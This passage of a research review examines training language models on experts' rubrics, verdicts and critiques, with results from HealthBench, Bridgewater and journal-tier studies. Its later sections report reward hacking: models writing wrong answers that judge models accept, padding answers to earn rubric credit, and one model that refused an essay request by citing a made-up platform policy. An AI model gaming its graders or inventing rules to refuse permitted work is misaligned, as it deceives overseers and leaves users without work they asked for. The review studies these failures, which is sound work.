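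On HealthBench, the model trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the copy trained without rubrics. A model trained with rubrics on science questions did up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, so the benefit extends to tests that aren't graded with rubrics.

In the method that did best, the judge read the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gave the response a single score from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to tune. A generic checklist used for every question, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

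Newer results are positive but smaller. Yu's team trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. They used a program to check the criteria it could, such as the time shown on a clock, and a judge model to check the rest. Across three sets of training data, their method beat reinforcement learning with an ordinary verifier by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 tests. Most of those questions have a checkable answer, so this is evidence that rubrics can help when added to a verifier, but only weak evidence that they can replace one.

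Bansal and colleagues work for the investment company Vanguard, and they present their October 2026 method as a way to train models for finance. The task is to rewrite a user's question so that a search engine finds the right documents. An annotator graded about 100 rewrites and explained the grades, and the team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria:

- keeping the user's meaning (0.35)
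- keeping important names and dates (0.25)
- being specific (0.25)
- being a clean search query (0.15).

A judge model scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The reward combines the weighted criterion scores with a score for whether the search found the answer.

They tested this on general-knowledge questions, not financial ones:

| Reward used in training | Answer in top three results | Questions that gave the model something to learn |
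|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | 71.9% | – |
| Pass or fail | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded search score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded search score plus rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 43.9–44.6% |

The last column gives the share of questions on which the model's eight attempts earned different rewards. Partial credit raised this share greatly, but the search results improved only when the team added the rubric. The paper's headline improvement of up to 6% is measured against a pass-or-fail reward, and training with that reward gave worse results than using the original questions. Compared with the original questions, the gain is 2.1 points. That is still a reasonable gain from 100 graded examples, but it provides very little evidence about financial judgement.

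### Who should write the criteria?

HealthBench comes with physicians' rubrics, so Gunjal and colleagues could compare them with rubrics written by a model. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on another 1,000:

| What the copy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
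| Judge's score from 1 to 10, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Training with the physicians' rubrics worked much better than training on the expert answers (34.8% against 20.4%). One likely reason is that a rubric lets the model practise on its own responses instead of imitating human prose.

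The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', as long as the model could see a reference answer. This is impressive because physicians also wrote the criteria for the test, which should have favoured the copy trained on physicians' criteria. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, since removing the reference answers lowered the score by 3.9 points. On this view, experts still have to contribute, but they can write a good answer and leave the criteria to a model.

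Another result in the paper weakens that conclusion. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the trained model scored 34.2%, almost the same as with physicians' rubrics. That run used slightly more training data, so the comparison isn't exact. But GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might well write better criteria for common medical questions. It's less clear that a model could write criteria reflecting the judgement of a particular hospital or fund, which it has had no chance to learn.

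Experts may be most useful for predicting mistakes. The score was 37.2% with or without the model-written pitfalls in the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at writing pitfalls because it requires anticipating what will go wrong. A doctor who has seen patients bleed after taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner knows to list that combination as a mistake. If so, it would make sense for a model to draft the routine criteria and an expert to add the pitfalls, but the paper didn't test pitfalls written by experts.

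### Can a checklist capture how an expert weighs things?

A weighted sum gives each criterion the same value whatever else the response contains, but experts don't judge that way. Suppose there are two sensible plans for the man who falls. His doctor could start the drug today and book blood tests to monitor it, or wait six weeks and book an appointment to reconsider. If the rubric gives points separately for each of the four parts, then

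$$\text{score}(\text{start, tests}) + \text{score}(\text{wait, appointment}) = \text{score}(\text{start, appointment}) + \text{score}(\text{wait, tests})$$

because both sides add up the same four weights. The plans on the right make no sense. One starts a drug and books an appointment to decide whether to start it, and the other monitors a drug that the man isn't taking. Yet whatever weights the doctor chooses, at least one of these two plans must score as high as the worse of the sensible ones.

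The doctor can fix this by adding a criterion such as "the follow-up fits the decision". But each fix covers only one combination, and the doctor has to think of it in advance. Builders of expert systems had much the same problem with exceptions to their rules.

A checklist also gives no credit for a good idea that its author didn't have. Suppose a response points out that the man's falls began when he started taking sleeping pills, so stopping them might make the blood thinner much safer. If the doctor missed this when writing the checklist, the response earns nothing for it. On a test that corrects for length, the extra sentence could lower the score.

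We can't tell from the current evidence how serious these problems are. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the importance labels did no harm (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them). This is only weak evidence that weighing matters little, because HealthBench scores responses by adding up points, and a model that mentions all the right factors but weighs them badly could still do well. A fairer test would have doctors compare whole decisions without a rubric.

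Writing a new rubric for each case, as HealthBench's physicians did, answers part of the objection. The doctor weighs the considerations while writing the rubric, and can give the falls 5 points for this man and 1 point for a steadier patient. A model trained on the resulting scores might learn that steadiness explains the difference, but it would need enough similar cases, because the scores don't include the doctor's reasons.

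The judge model can instead weigh the criteria itself, as in Gunjal's best method. A judge that gives one overall score can mark down a plan whose parts don't fit together, and can reward the remark about the sleeping pills. But the expert then has less say over how the factors combine, and the score depends more on the judgement of a model such as GPT-4o-mini.

Experts can also write criteria for the reasoning instead of the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes such criteria as a way to catch a model that reaches the right answer through faulty logic. They suit questions where experts disagree about the answer but agree on what to consider. *MoReBench* (2025) applies them to moral dilemmas, with 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 expert criteria for things like identifying the moral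 considerations, weighing trade-offs and giving practical advice. Models' results on mathematics, code and science tests didn't predict how well they did on it, so skill at reasoning with checkable answers may not carry over to moral reasoning.

For the man who falls, one such criterion might be "says what would change the decision". This comes closer to testing whether the model weighs the factors than "mentions the risk of bleeding" does, and a model can't satisfy it just by listing factors. The model could still name a condition that doesn't influence its decision. A developer could check this by changing that detail of the case and seeing whether the model decides differently.

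Finally, experts can revise a rubric during training, after seeing how the model responds to it. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that draw on a model's past failures or on differences between its responses, and others that evolve with the model during training. If a response mentions the sleeping pills, the doctor can add a criterion for them. If the model starts writing "I have carefully weighed the risks" without comparing them, the doctor can require the comparison. Revision can also close some of the loopholes that models find when they are trained hard against a fixed judge.

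OpenAI does something similar between versions of its models. Its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and its researchers turn the physicians' feedback into rubrics and other criteria. The company describes these mainly as a way to measure progress, so it isn't clear how much they are used as rewards in training. Revising rubrics on this scale takes a lot of expert time, which rubrics were partly meant to save. A model could revise them instead, but it might not recognize the merits and mistakes that the expert had missed.

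## Do models need the expert's reasons, or only the verdicts?

Verdicts can be enough for narrow, repeated judgements. In the clearest case, a model trained on experts' labels beat stronger models that had only written instructions from the same kind of expert. Reasons probably matter more when a model has to produce new work or deal with an unfamiliar case, but few studies have tested this directly.

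Asking only for verdicts avoids much of the difficulty experts have in explaining their judgments. A doctor who can't say how unsteady is too unsteady can still say "treat" or "wait" for each patient. Verdicts are also quicker to record, although the expert still has to think through each case.

The drawback is that each verdict carries little information. A choice between two options gives a model at most one bit, and a choice between four gives at most two. If the doctor records only "wait", the model can't infer from that case whether the doctor was worried about the falls, the ibuprofen or the man's wishes, and it may need data from many more patients to learn the reason. A one-sentence explanation could supply that reason directly, provided it is true.

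A model trained only on experts' verdicts can still reason. Developers can train it to give the verdict immediately, or let it write its own reasoning first and then check its answer against the expert's verdict. Much of the evidence that seems to be about experts' reasons is about whether the model should reason before it answers.

### Sorting documents for investors

The hedge fund Bridgewater described one of the best examples in June 2026, in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out what mattered from the constant stream of news, research and email that its investors read. It tested six tasks. Three involved judging whether a document was relevant, for example whether a central bank's statement signalled where interest rates were heading. The other three mostly involved finding where the boilerplate began.

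Investors find these tasks easy but have trouble explaining how they do them. They would skip an article about President Trump insisting that Greenland is his but read one about US shares falling after he threatened China with tariffs, even though both articles combine finance and geopolitics.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and redesigned some tasks. For example, they had the models sort relevant articles into interesting and uninteresting ones, because a small company's first sale of shares is financial news but hardly matters to an investor who studies whole economies. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. Automatic methods of improving the prompts didn't raise accuracy further, so it stayed below the 80% minimum the investors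 wanted.

Bridgewater then tried training its own models, starting with labels from outside companies whose workers weren't finance experts. The models did badly. When the team read the models' reasoning, it found that many of the labels were wrong.

Having experts relabel everything would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the non-expert labels and tested it on the same documents. They sent the experts only the documents where the model's prediction differed from the label, because those documents were either difficult or probably mislabeled.

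This works well if the non-experts' mistakes are scattered. If they always label small share sales as interesting, the model will learn to do the same, and no expert will ever see those articles. Having experts check a random sample of the uncontested labels would help catch such mistakes. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) similarly uses disagreement between models to decide where experts should spend their time, but also requires them to write a reason for each label.

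Bridgewater used the corrected labels as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model wrote its own reasoning and the labels determined what it earned:

| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Best commercial model, with the improved prompts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, final training recipe | 84.7% |

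The final model made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best commercial model and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Good labels alone weren't enough to achieve this, since with standard reinforcement learning the model still did worse than the commercial one. The final training method rotated through the tasks, changed how it limited each update, and penalized the model for drifting too far from its best earlier version. Removing any one of these changes lowered accuracy to between 72% and 75%.

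The experts' instructions summarized their reasons, so the result suggests that the model learned something from the labelled examples that the instructions left out. The comparison isn't clean, because Bridgewater didn't fine-tune the commercial models or train Qwen on experts' explanations, and Thinking Machines sells the training service that Bridgewater used.

The tasks also have fairly definite answers. Where the boilerplate in an email begins is almost a matter of fact, unlike whether to buy a company's shares.

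The commercial models Bridgewater tested are also out of date now. GPT-5.4 was among the newest, and several stronger generations have appeared since. Bridgewater saw little improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but that is weak evidence about later models. Some evidence suggests that general progress doesn't automatically bring expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between two AI safety research proposals at a time. Claude Fable 5 matched the preferences of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement between people.

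### Rating an argument with one digit

Conceptual questions are much harder to label than emails, but verdicts have helped there too. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on LMCA, the dataset of rated critiques. The model reads a position and a critique and answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning.

The researchers had practical reasons for leaving out the reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning would have required a good human-written trace for every critique, and LMCA has ratings but few comments. Writing traces is also far more work than rating critiques. And a judge that reasons gives a somewhat different rating each time, so a stable score requires several attempts.

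They first checked how much accuracy judges would lose without reasoning. Their error measure is based on how often a judge puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order. Without reasoning, the untrained Qwen model's error rose slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose more, from 0.050 to 0.065.

A model gives each digit a probability, and the judge's rating is the average digit weighted by those probabilities. Training only on that average would have been risky, because a model could produce 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The researchers instead spread the target around the expert's rating in a bell curve:

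$$q_k \propto e^{-(k-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $q_k$ is the target probability for digit $k$, $\mu$ is the expert's rating on the same scale and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. If the rating is 6 and $\sigma$ is 1, the target is about 40% for 6, 24% each for 5 and 7, and 5% each for 4 and 8. Training then minimizes

$$-\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the model's own probability. A near miss costs much less than a wild one, which makes sense when the experts themselves are unsure whether a critique deserves a 6 or a 7.

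The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and the judge improved every time. After three passes through the training data, it had closed about half the gap with Opus 4.8. More training helped further on the one division where they tried it:

| Language of the test critiques | Error before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
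| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run halved the error using 262 rated critiques, few enough for a small group of experts to supply. However, this judge mainly learned one person's standard, Emery Cooper's.

The gains came mostly from rejecting bad critiques, especially those written by models. In one test set, the experts rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or below on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the model rated 29% of these at 0.9 or above, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. After training, it rated none of either kind that high.

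The judge may simply have learned to penalize the fluent, confident style of a language model. The rewritten critiques tested this, and the trained judge kept its advantage when the wording changed, so it hadn't just memorized phrases. The Mandarin results were weaker at first, and two of the five divisions got worse after three passes, but the longer run suggests that this was partly because training had stopped too early. The judge could still be relying on a superficial cue that survives both paraphrase and translation, such as a type of objection that models overuse.

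The way LMCA was built may also exaggerate the gain. Judge models filtered the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset, so the bad critiques that remained tended to be ones that fool judge models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few hundred ratings can teach a model to spot bad critiques that sound plausible, but weaker evidence that they can teach it to tell a good critique from an excellent one.

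### Predicting where a paper was published

Verdicts can come from sources other than a panel. Journals have accepted and rejected papers for decades, and Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used the outcomes as training data in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They covered eight social sciences and tested management in the most detail.

They sorted 19 management journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". A language model then summarized the research idea in each article, leaving out the findings, the authors and the journal. Gong's team fine-tuned models on 4,479 of these summaries to give the tier and nothing else, and tested them on 120 newer ones, with 30 from each tier. For comparison, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the same summaries:

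| Who or what chose the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading models from early 2026, average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of the experts, ignoring ties | 41.6% |
| Four models fine-tuned on tiers alone | 55.0–59.2% |

The fine-tuned models clearly beat the experts at predicting the journal's tier, but this doesn't show that the models recognize good ideas better than editors do. A good idea can end up in a minor journal because the study was badly done, and a modest one can reach a top journal through excellent methods. Also, the survey asked the experts to rate the quality of each idea, while the models had learned from thousands of examples to predict the tier.

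The models may have relied partly on topic. One of the third-tier journals is *Leadership Quarterly*, so a model could learn that papers about leadership tend to belong in the third tier. Gong and colleagues argue that such shortcuts don't explain the results, because untrained models scored close to chance. But a model would have to be trained on this dataset to learn which topics go with which tier. When the researchers tried a prompt that named lists of journals, models often matched summaries to journals by topic and style.

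Another test suggests that much of what the models learned was where the boundaries between tiers lie. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 already picked the better of two summaries 76.0% of the time, so it could put ideas in roughly the right order. Fine-tuning raised this to 84.3%. The experts had a similar problem with boundaries, agreeing moderately well about order but hardly better than chance about the exact tier.

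### Why reasoning did worse

Reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached only 40.3% on the same management test. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgement is tacit, so putting it into words interferes with it. That would fit the research on experts' explanations, but details of the experiment could also explain the low score.

The reward was 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 otherwise, and the reasoning had to support the answer. With equal numbers of papers in each tier, a model that always chose a middle tier would earn

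$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.40$$

on average, while one that always chose the top or bottom tier would earn 0.325. An unsure model therefore had a reason to stay in the middle.

The scoring also differed. Gong's team averaged the reasoning model's accuracy over eight attempts, but took the single most probable answer from each fine-tuned model. If a model gives the right tier 45% of the time and each wrong tier less often, it scores 45% by the first method and 100% by the second.

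Reinforcement learning did much better in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The model read the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, reasoned about them, and predicted which had more citations. The only reward was for choosing correctly. With about 720,000 pairs available for training, a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 69.7% to 82.7% accuracy, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. A copy trained only on computer science papers also improved by 3 to 7 points in other fields.

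Citations measure popularity as well as quality, so this isn't a pure test of judgement either. But it shows that a model can learn to reach human verdicts by reasoning, without seeing anyone's reasons. The much larger dataset and the simpler choice between two papers may both have helped.

Written reasoning doesn't always improve a model's performance on subjective tasks. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning on such tasks, a model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing after about 70 training steps. Guessing the label earned at least as much reward and used far fewer tokens. Requiring commercial models to reason also lowered their scores on most of the tasks.

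### When reasoning helped and ratings didn't

The strongest evidence that models need only the verdicts comes from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*. They had human ratings of stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers, but no record of the raters' reasons. For each item, they asked a reasoning model for 16 reasoning traces, each ending in a rating, and kept the first whose rating matched the human one. Models are trained on mathematics in the same way, except that the traces are checked against a known correct answer instead of a human rating.

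They then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model on the traces and ratings, and compared it with a copy trained on ratings alone. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model ranks everything in the same order as people do, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

| What was rated | Before training | Ratings alone | Ratings with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
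| Complexity of a story | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 |
| How engaging a story is | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.322 |
| Translations | 0.171 | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Correctness of a chatbot's answer | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.297 |
| Average of all eight kinds of rating | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

Ratings alone gave no improvement on average, while traces raised agreement by more than 40%. However, the comparison put the ratings-only copy at a disadvantage, because it started as a model that reasons before answering and the training taught it to skip that step. A model designed to answer directly, like the conceptual reasoning judge, might have lost less.

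The traces also weren't the raters' reasons. On a five-point scale, a model guessing at random would match the human rating at least once in 16 attempts with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{16} \approx 97\%$$

so a match is weak evidence that the model reasoned as the person did. In a contest where the answer is 113, a lucky guess is much rarer. The method also discards any item where the model never reaches the human rating, and those may be the items where people have most to teach it.

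The story ratings suggest that reasoning may be more useful when a judgment can be broken into parts. The traces helped a great deal with complexity, which a reader can judge by looking at the characters, the plot and how they fit together. But they made agreement much worse for engagement, which is more of an overall impression. Zhang and colleagues suspect a shortage of good data for engagement, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

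Smaller pieces of evidence also favour reasoning, at least for hard cases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) finds that small judge models gain most from reasoning when two answers differ subtly. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning helps judges less on tasks where more cases demand reasoning. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), a model learned to rate how natural an answer sounds. Adding explanations to one set of training ratings reduced its errors on five of seven test sets, mostly by a small amount.

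### Where verdicts run out

Training on verdicts alone works best when new cases resemble the old ones and the label keeps the same meaning. Bridgewater's document sorting meets both conditions. People can also use the trained model's confidence to decide which cases to leave to an expert. Across Gong's eight fields, the fine-tuned models were right about 95% of the time on the 10% of cases where they were most confident.

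The same models did much worse outside their own field. Those trained on management averaged 32% to 38% in the other seven fields. Training on older papers also lowered scores. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new ones, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. The model trained on older papers rated too many ideas as exceptional because standards had risen.

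Scoring proposals on explicit criteria can predict an expert's choices better than giving a model a few of the expert's verdicts. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven quantum researchers each chose between two research proposals 15 times. A model scored every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and importance, and each criterion's weight was adjusted to fit the researcher's choices. This method scored 0.693 at predicting later choices, compared with 0.479 for a model that had the 15 choices in its prompt. General weights that ignored the individual's choices scored 0.680, so nearly all of the advantage came from the shared criteria and weights rather than the 15 verdicts.

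Producing new work is harder than judging it. Tong and colleagues used a small version of their citation judge as the reward for training another model to propose research ideas. Three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. They did so 73.0% of the time when the reward came from a judge that had never learned from citations, so the human verdicts accounted for only part of the improvement. Nobody carried out the ideas to test whether they were good. An expert's explanation can also introduce an idea the model would never have tried, which a judge can't do because it only chooses among the ideas the model produces.

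Verdicts are also a poor basis for explaining a decision. If the man who falls asks why he should wait, a model trained only on the verdicts "treat" and "wait" can offer a plausible reason, but its reasons were never checked against the doctor's during training. A comment such as "you ignored how unsteady he is" also shows the model what to change, which a score alone doesn't.

The doctor's reasons would matter most if the treatment changed. Suppose a new drug prevents clots without making bleeding more likely. A model that has learned from verdicts to wait whenever a patient is unsteady may keep waiting. If the doctor had explained that a fall could cause a bleed in the head, the model would have some basis for dropping that caution. The doctor needn't explain every decision. A developer could ask for a reason only when the doctor's verdict differs from the model's prediction, as Bridgewater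 saved its experts for the contested labels.

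## What happens when a model is trained hard against a copy of expert judgement?

The model usually improves at first. Then the scores from the copy keep rising while the quality the real expert would see stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it can undo much of what a developer gains from good ratings or a careful rubric.

Experts can't grade every answer that reinforcement learning produces, so a judge model does it, guided by their rubrics, ratings or comments. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score from such a judge as

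$$J = q + b + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $b$ is the effect of the judge's biases (such as liking long or flattering answers) and $\varepsilon$ is random error.

Suppose each extra paragraph of general safety advice to the man who falls adds half a point to $b$ and takes a quarter of a point off $q$, because he has to read it. The judge's score still rises by a quarter of a point. Early in training, the model can also raise its score by making better decisions about the drug, so $q$ rises. Once it has learned to make good decisions, adding paragraphs is the easiest way left to raise the score, and $q$ starts to fall.

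Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of human raters. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they found that as training moved the model away from its starting point, quality at first rose with the square root of the distance and then declined.

### The same approval, worth less

In mathematics, an answer key can show how far a judge has gone wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics but rewarded them for convincing a judge model that their answers were right, without using the key. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, changed as follows over 150 training steps:

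| Judge's parameters | Answers that were right | Answers the judge accepted | Accepted answers that were right, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 49% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 58% → 27% |
| 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 70% → 57% |

The last column divides the share of right answers by the share of accepted ones. The judges didn't change, but their approval became weaker evidence because training had taught the model to write wrong answers that they accept. A high score from a judge is therefore much less informative about a model trained against that judge than about one that wasn't.

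The mistakes that the judge accepts can look plausible. In one example, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and a larger student model gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Every earlier step was correct, and the seven-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

These are tiny models, and 150 steps of training on the answer key didn't measurably improve the smallest one either. So the judges may not have caused its lack of progress, though they probably caused the falls in accuracy.

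### Earning points without better answers

Rubrics tell the judge what to look for, but models can exploit them too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, three more capable models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

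With the weak judge, the share of new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. The most common was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only half of it. An example would be accepting an answer that discussed only the man's stroke risk as meeting "compares his risk of a stroke with his risk of a serious bleed". Judges also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for being on roughly the right topic.

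The rubric can be at fault even if the judge applies it correctly. After medical training with the strong judge, leading models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they graded without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

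One likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. HealthBench puts 76% of its weight on such criteria. Gunjal's team trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge and tested on HealthBench, so some of the gains they found from rubrics may come from answers that are more complete but worse in ways the test hardly measures. All the judges in Mahmoud's comparison were models, though, so it doesn't establish which answers doctors would prefer.

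### Going back to the expert

A developer can also return to the expert during training and correct the judge. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this on two tasks that no program can check. In one, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was given a proposal for alignment research and had to plan the best first experiment that would take about a week.

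The "expert" was a stronger language model, not a person. Claude Opus 4.1 graded the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 the plans, each writing a detailed critique before giving a score out of 100. A much weaker judge, based on the same model as the one in training, supplied the rewards. The procedure was:

1. Train the model against the judge.
2. Stop when the expert's scores start to fall, or after a set number of steps.
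3. Have the expert critique a sample of the model's latest outputs.
4. Update the judge with those critiques and resume training.

Because the expert was a model, Ye and Benton could also train directly on its scores, using around 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They treated these gains as the maximum and measured every other method by the "performance gap recovered":

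$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $S$ is the average score the expert gives the model's outputs before training, after training with the method, or after training directly on the expert's scores. Recovering 80% of the gap for stories therefore means raising the average score by about 31 points.

They updated the judge in two ways. One was to rewrite its prompt, using rubrics or examples drawn from the expert's critiques. The other was to fine-tune it on the critiques and scores:

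| Judge | Stories: gap recovered | Plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Prompted with rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, less feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

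Rewriting the prompt took few resources but soon stopped helping. For stories, nearly all the gain came with the first rubric. For plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions.

Fine-tuning worked much better but needed more feedback. Even 20 times fewer grades still means roughly 7,500 critiques, which would take a human expert about 1,250 hours to write at ten minutes each.

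Ye and Benton found that the fresh critiques mattered when they trained a new story-writing model from scratch. The model recovered the whole gap when trained against judges from the second and third rounds, but not against the first judge, which had been given only stories from the untrained model. Choosing which outputs to send to the expert made no difference in their tests of prompted judges, where outputs that were difficult for the judge were no more useful than random ones.

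### Why critiques beat scores

A judge that learned only from the expert's scores was far less robust. It had as much data as the best fine-tuned judge for stories, yet the model over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. But a judge fine-tuned using the critiques without the scores did as well as one fine-tuned using both.

A score of 62 doesn't show whether the plot or the prose was weak, so the judge may learn a shortcut, such as giving low marks to stories with a particular kind of ending. The shortcut works until the model being trained stops writing such endings. A critique that explains why the ending fails gives the judge reasoning that should also apply to other stories.

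The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of training on critiques. The judge trained on critiques also wrote its own critique before scoring, while the judge trained on scores produced a number immediately, so some of the benefit may come from reasoning while grading. This also means that the earlier success of the conceptual reasoning judge, which outputs a single digit, doesn't show that it would be safe to use as a reward.

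The results may overstate how well the method would work with human experts. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores typically varied by only 4 or 5 points, whereas human experts often disagree with one another. Opus also writes its critiques in prose that a language model learns from easily. Recovering 100% of the gap means getting scores from Opus as high as those of a model trained directly on its scores. That direct training eventually made the outputs repetitive, so Ye and Benton had to stop it early by hand.

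### Judges that reason before scoring

A model can earn high scores from an AI "expert" without doing good work, as Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used gpt-oss-120b as the expert and trained smaller models to copy its 0-to-9 scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring and others didn't. The researchers then used each judge's scores as rewards to train models on general requests.

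All the models trained against non-reasoning judges had over-optimised by the end of training. Most got the top score from their judge while the scores the expert gave them fell sharply. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. When models were trained against reasoning judges, the expert's scores kept rising, and rose fastest late in training.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs. When asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, one model refused, citing a supposed platform policy against writing essays. It made up the policy's text and added a note praising the refusal. They inspected more than 100 of its outputs, and all followed much the same pattern. Adding a warning about the trick to the expert's instructions didn't help. On the creative writing part of a public test judged by GPT-4.1, this eight-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini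 2.5 at 85.2%.

The judges' accuracy before models were trained against them did not predict this difference. A large non-reasoning judge agreed with the expert slightly more closely than a small reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but only models trained against the small one scored highly with the expert. Models also over-optimised against reasoning judges that had learned only from the expert's scores and not from its reasoning. Perhaps learning the reasoning made a judge copy the expert so closely that it shared the expert's weaknesses, and tricks that fooled the judge also fooled the expert.

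Many studies of expert judgement, including Ye and Benton's, use a model to grade the final results. Someone needs to read the outputs before trusting those grades, because a model may accept work that a human editor would reject, such as an essay that consists of a refusal. Reasoning doesn't always make a model a better judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that in creative writing, judges that gave only an answer usually led to better results than judges that reasoned.

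### What AI judges like and experts don't

AI judges can also disagree with experts about work that nobody has optimised to fool them. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, covers two versions of AI analyses of 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One version came from a simple prompt, and the other followed steps such as identifying hidden assumptions, looking for omissions and challenging the conclusions.

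Judges based on Claude, GPT and GLM models all scored the structured version higher, by 8% to 32%. Of the four human experts, who didn't know which version was which, two preferred the simple version because it was more concrete and stuck to the facts, one preferred the structured version for its deeper inferences, and one saw no real difference.

The judges gave the most credit for stating hidden assumptions, which the experts who preferred the simple version considered obvious. Experts tend to leave such assumptions out of their own explanations, and some seem not to want them in other people's. A trainee surgeon might have found them useful, so part of the disagreement is about who the analysis is for. Even with the scoring criteria removed, the judges chose the structured version 96.2% of the time.

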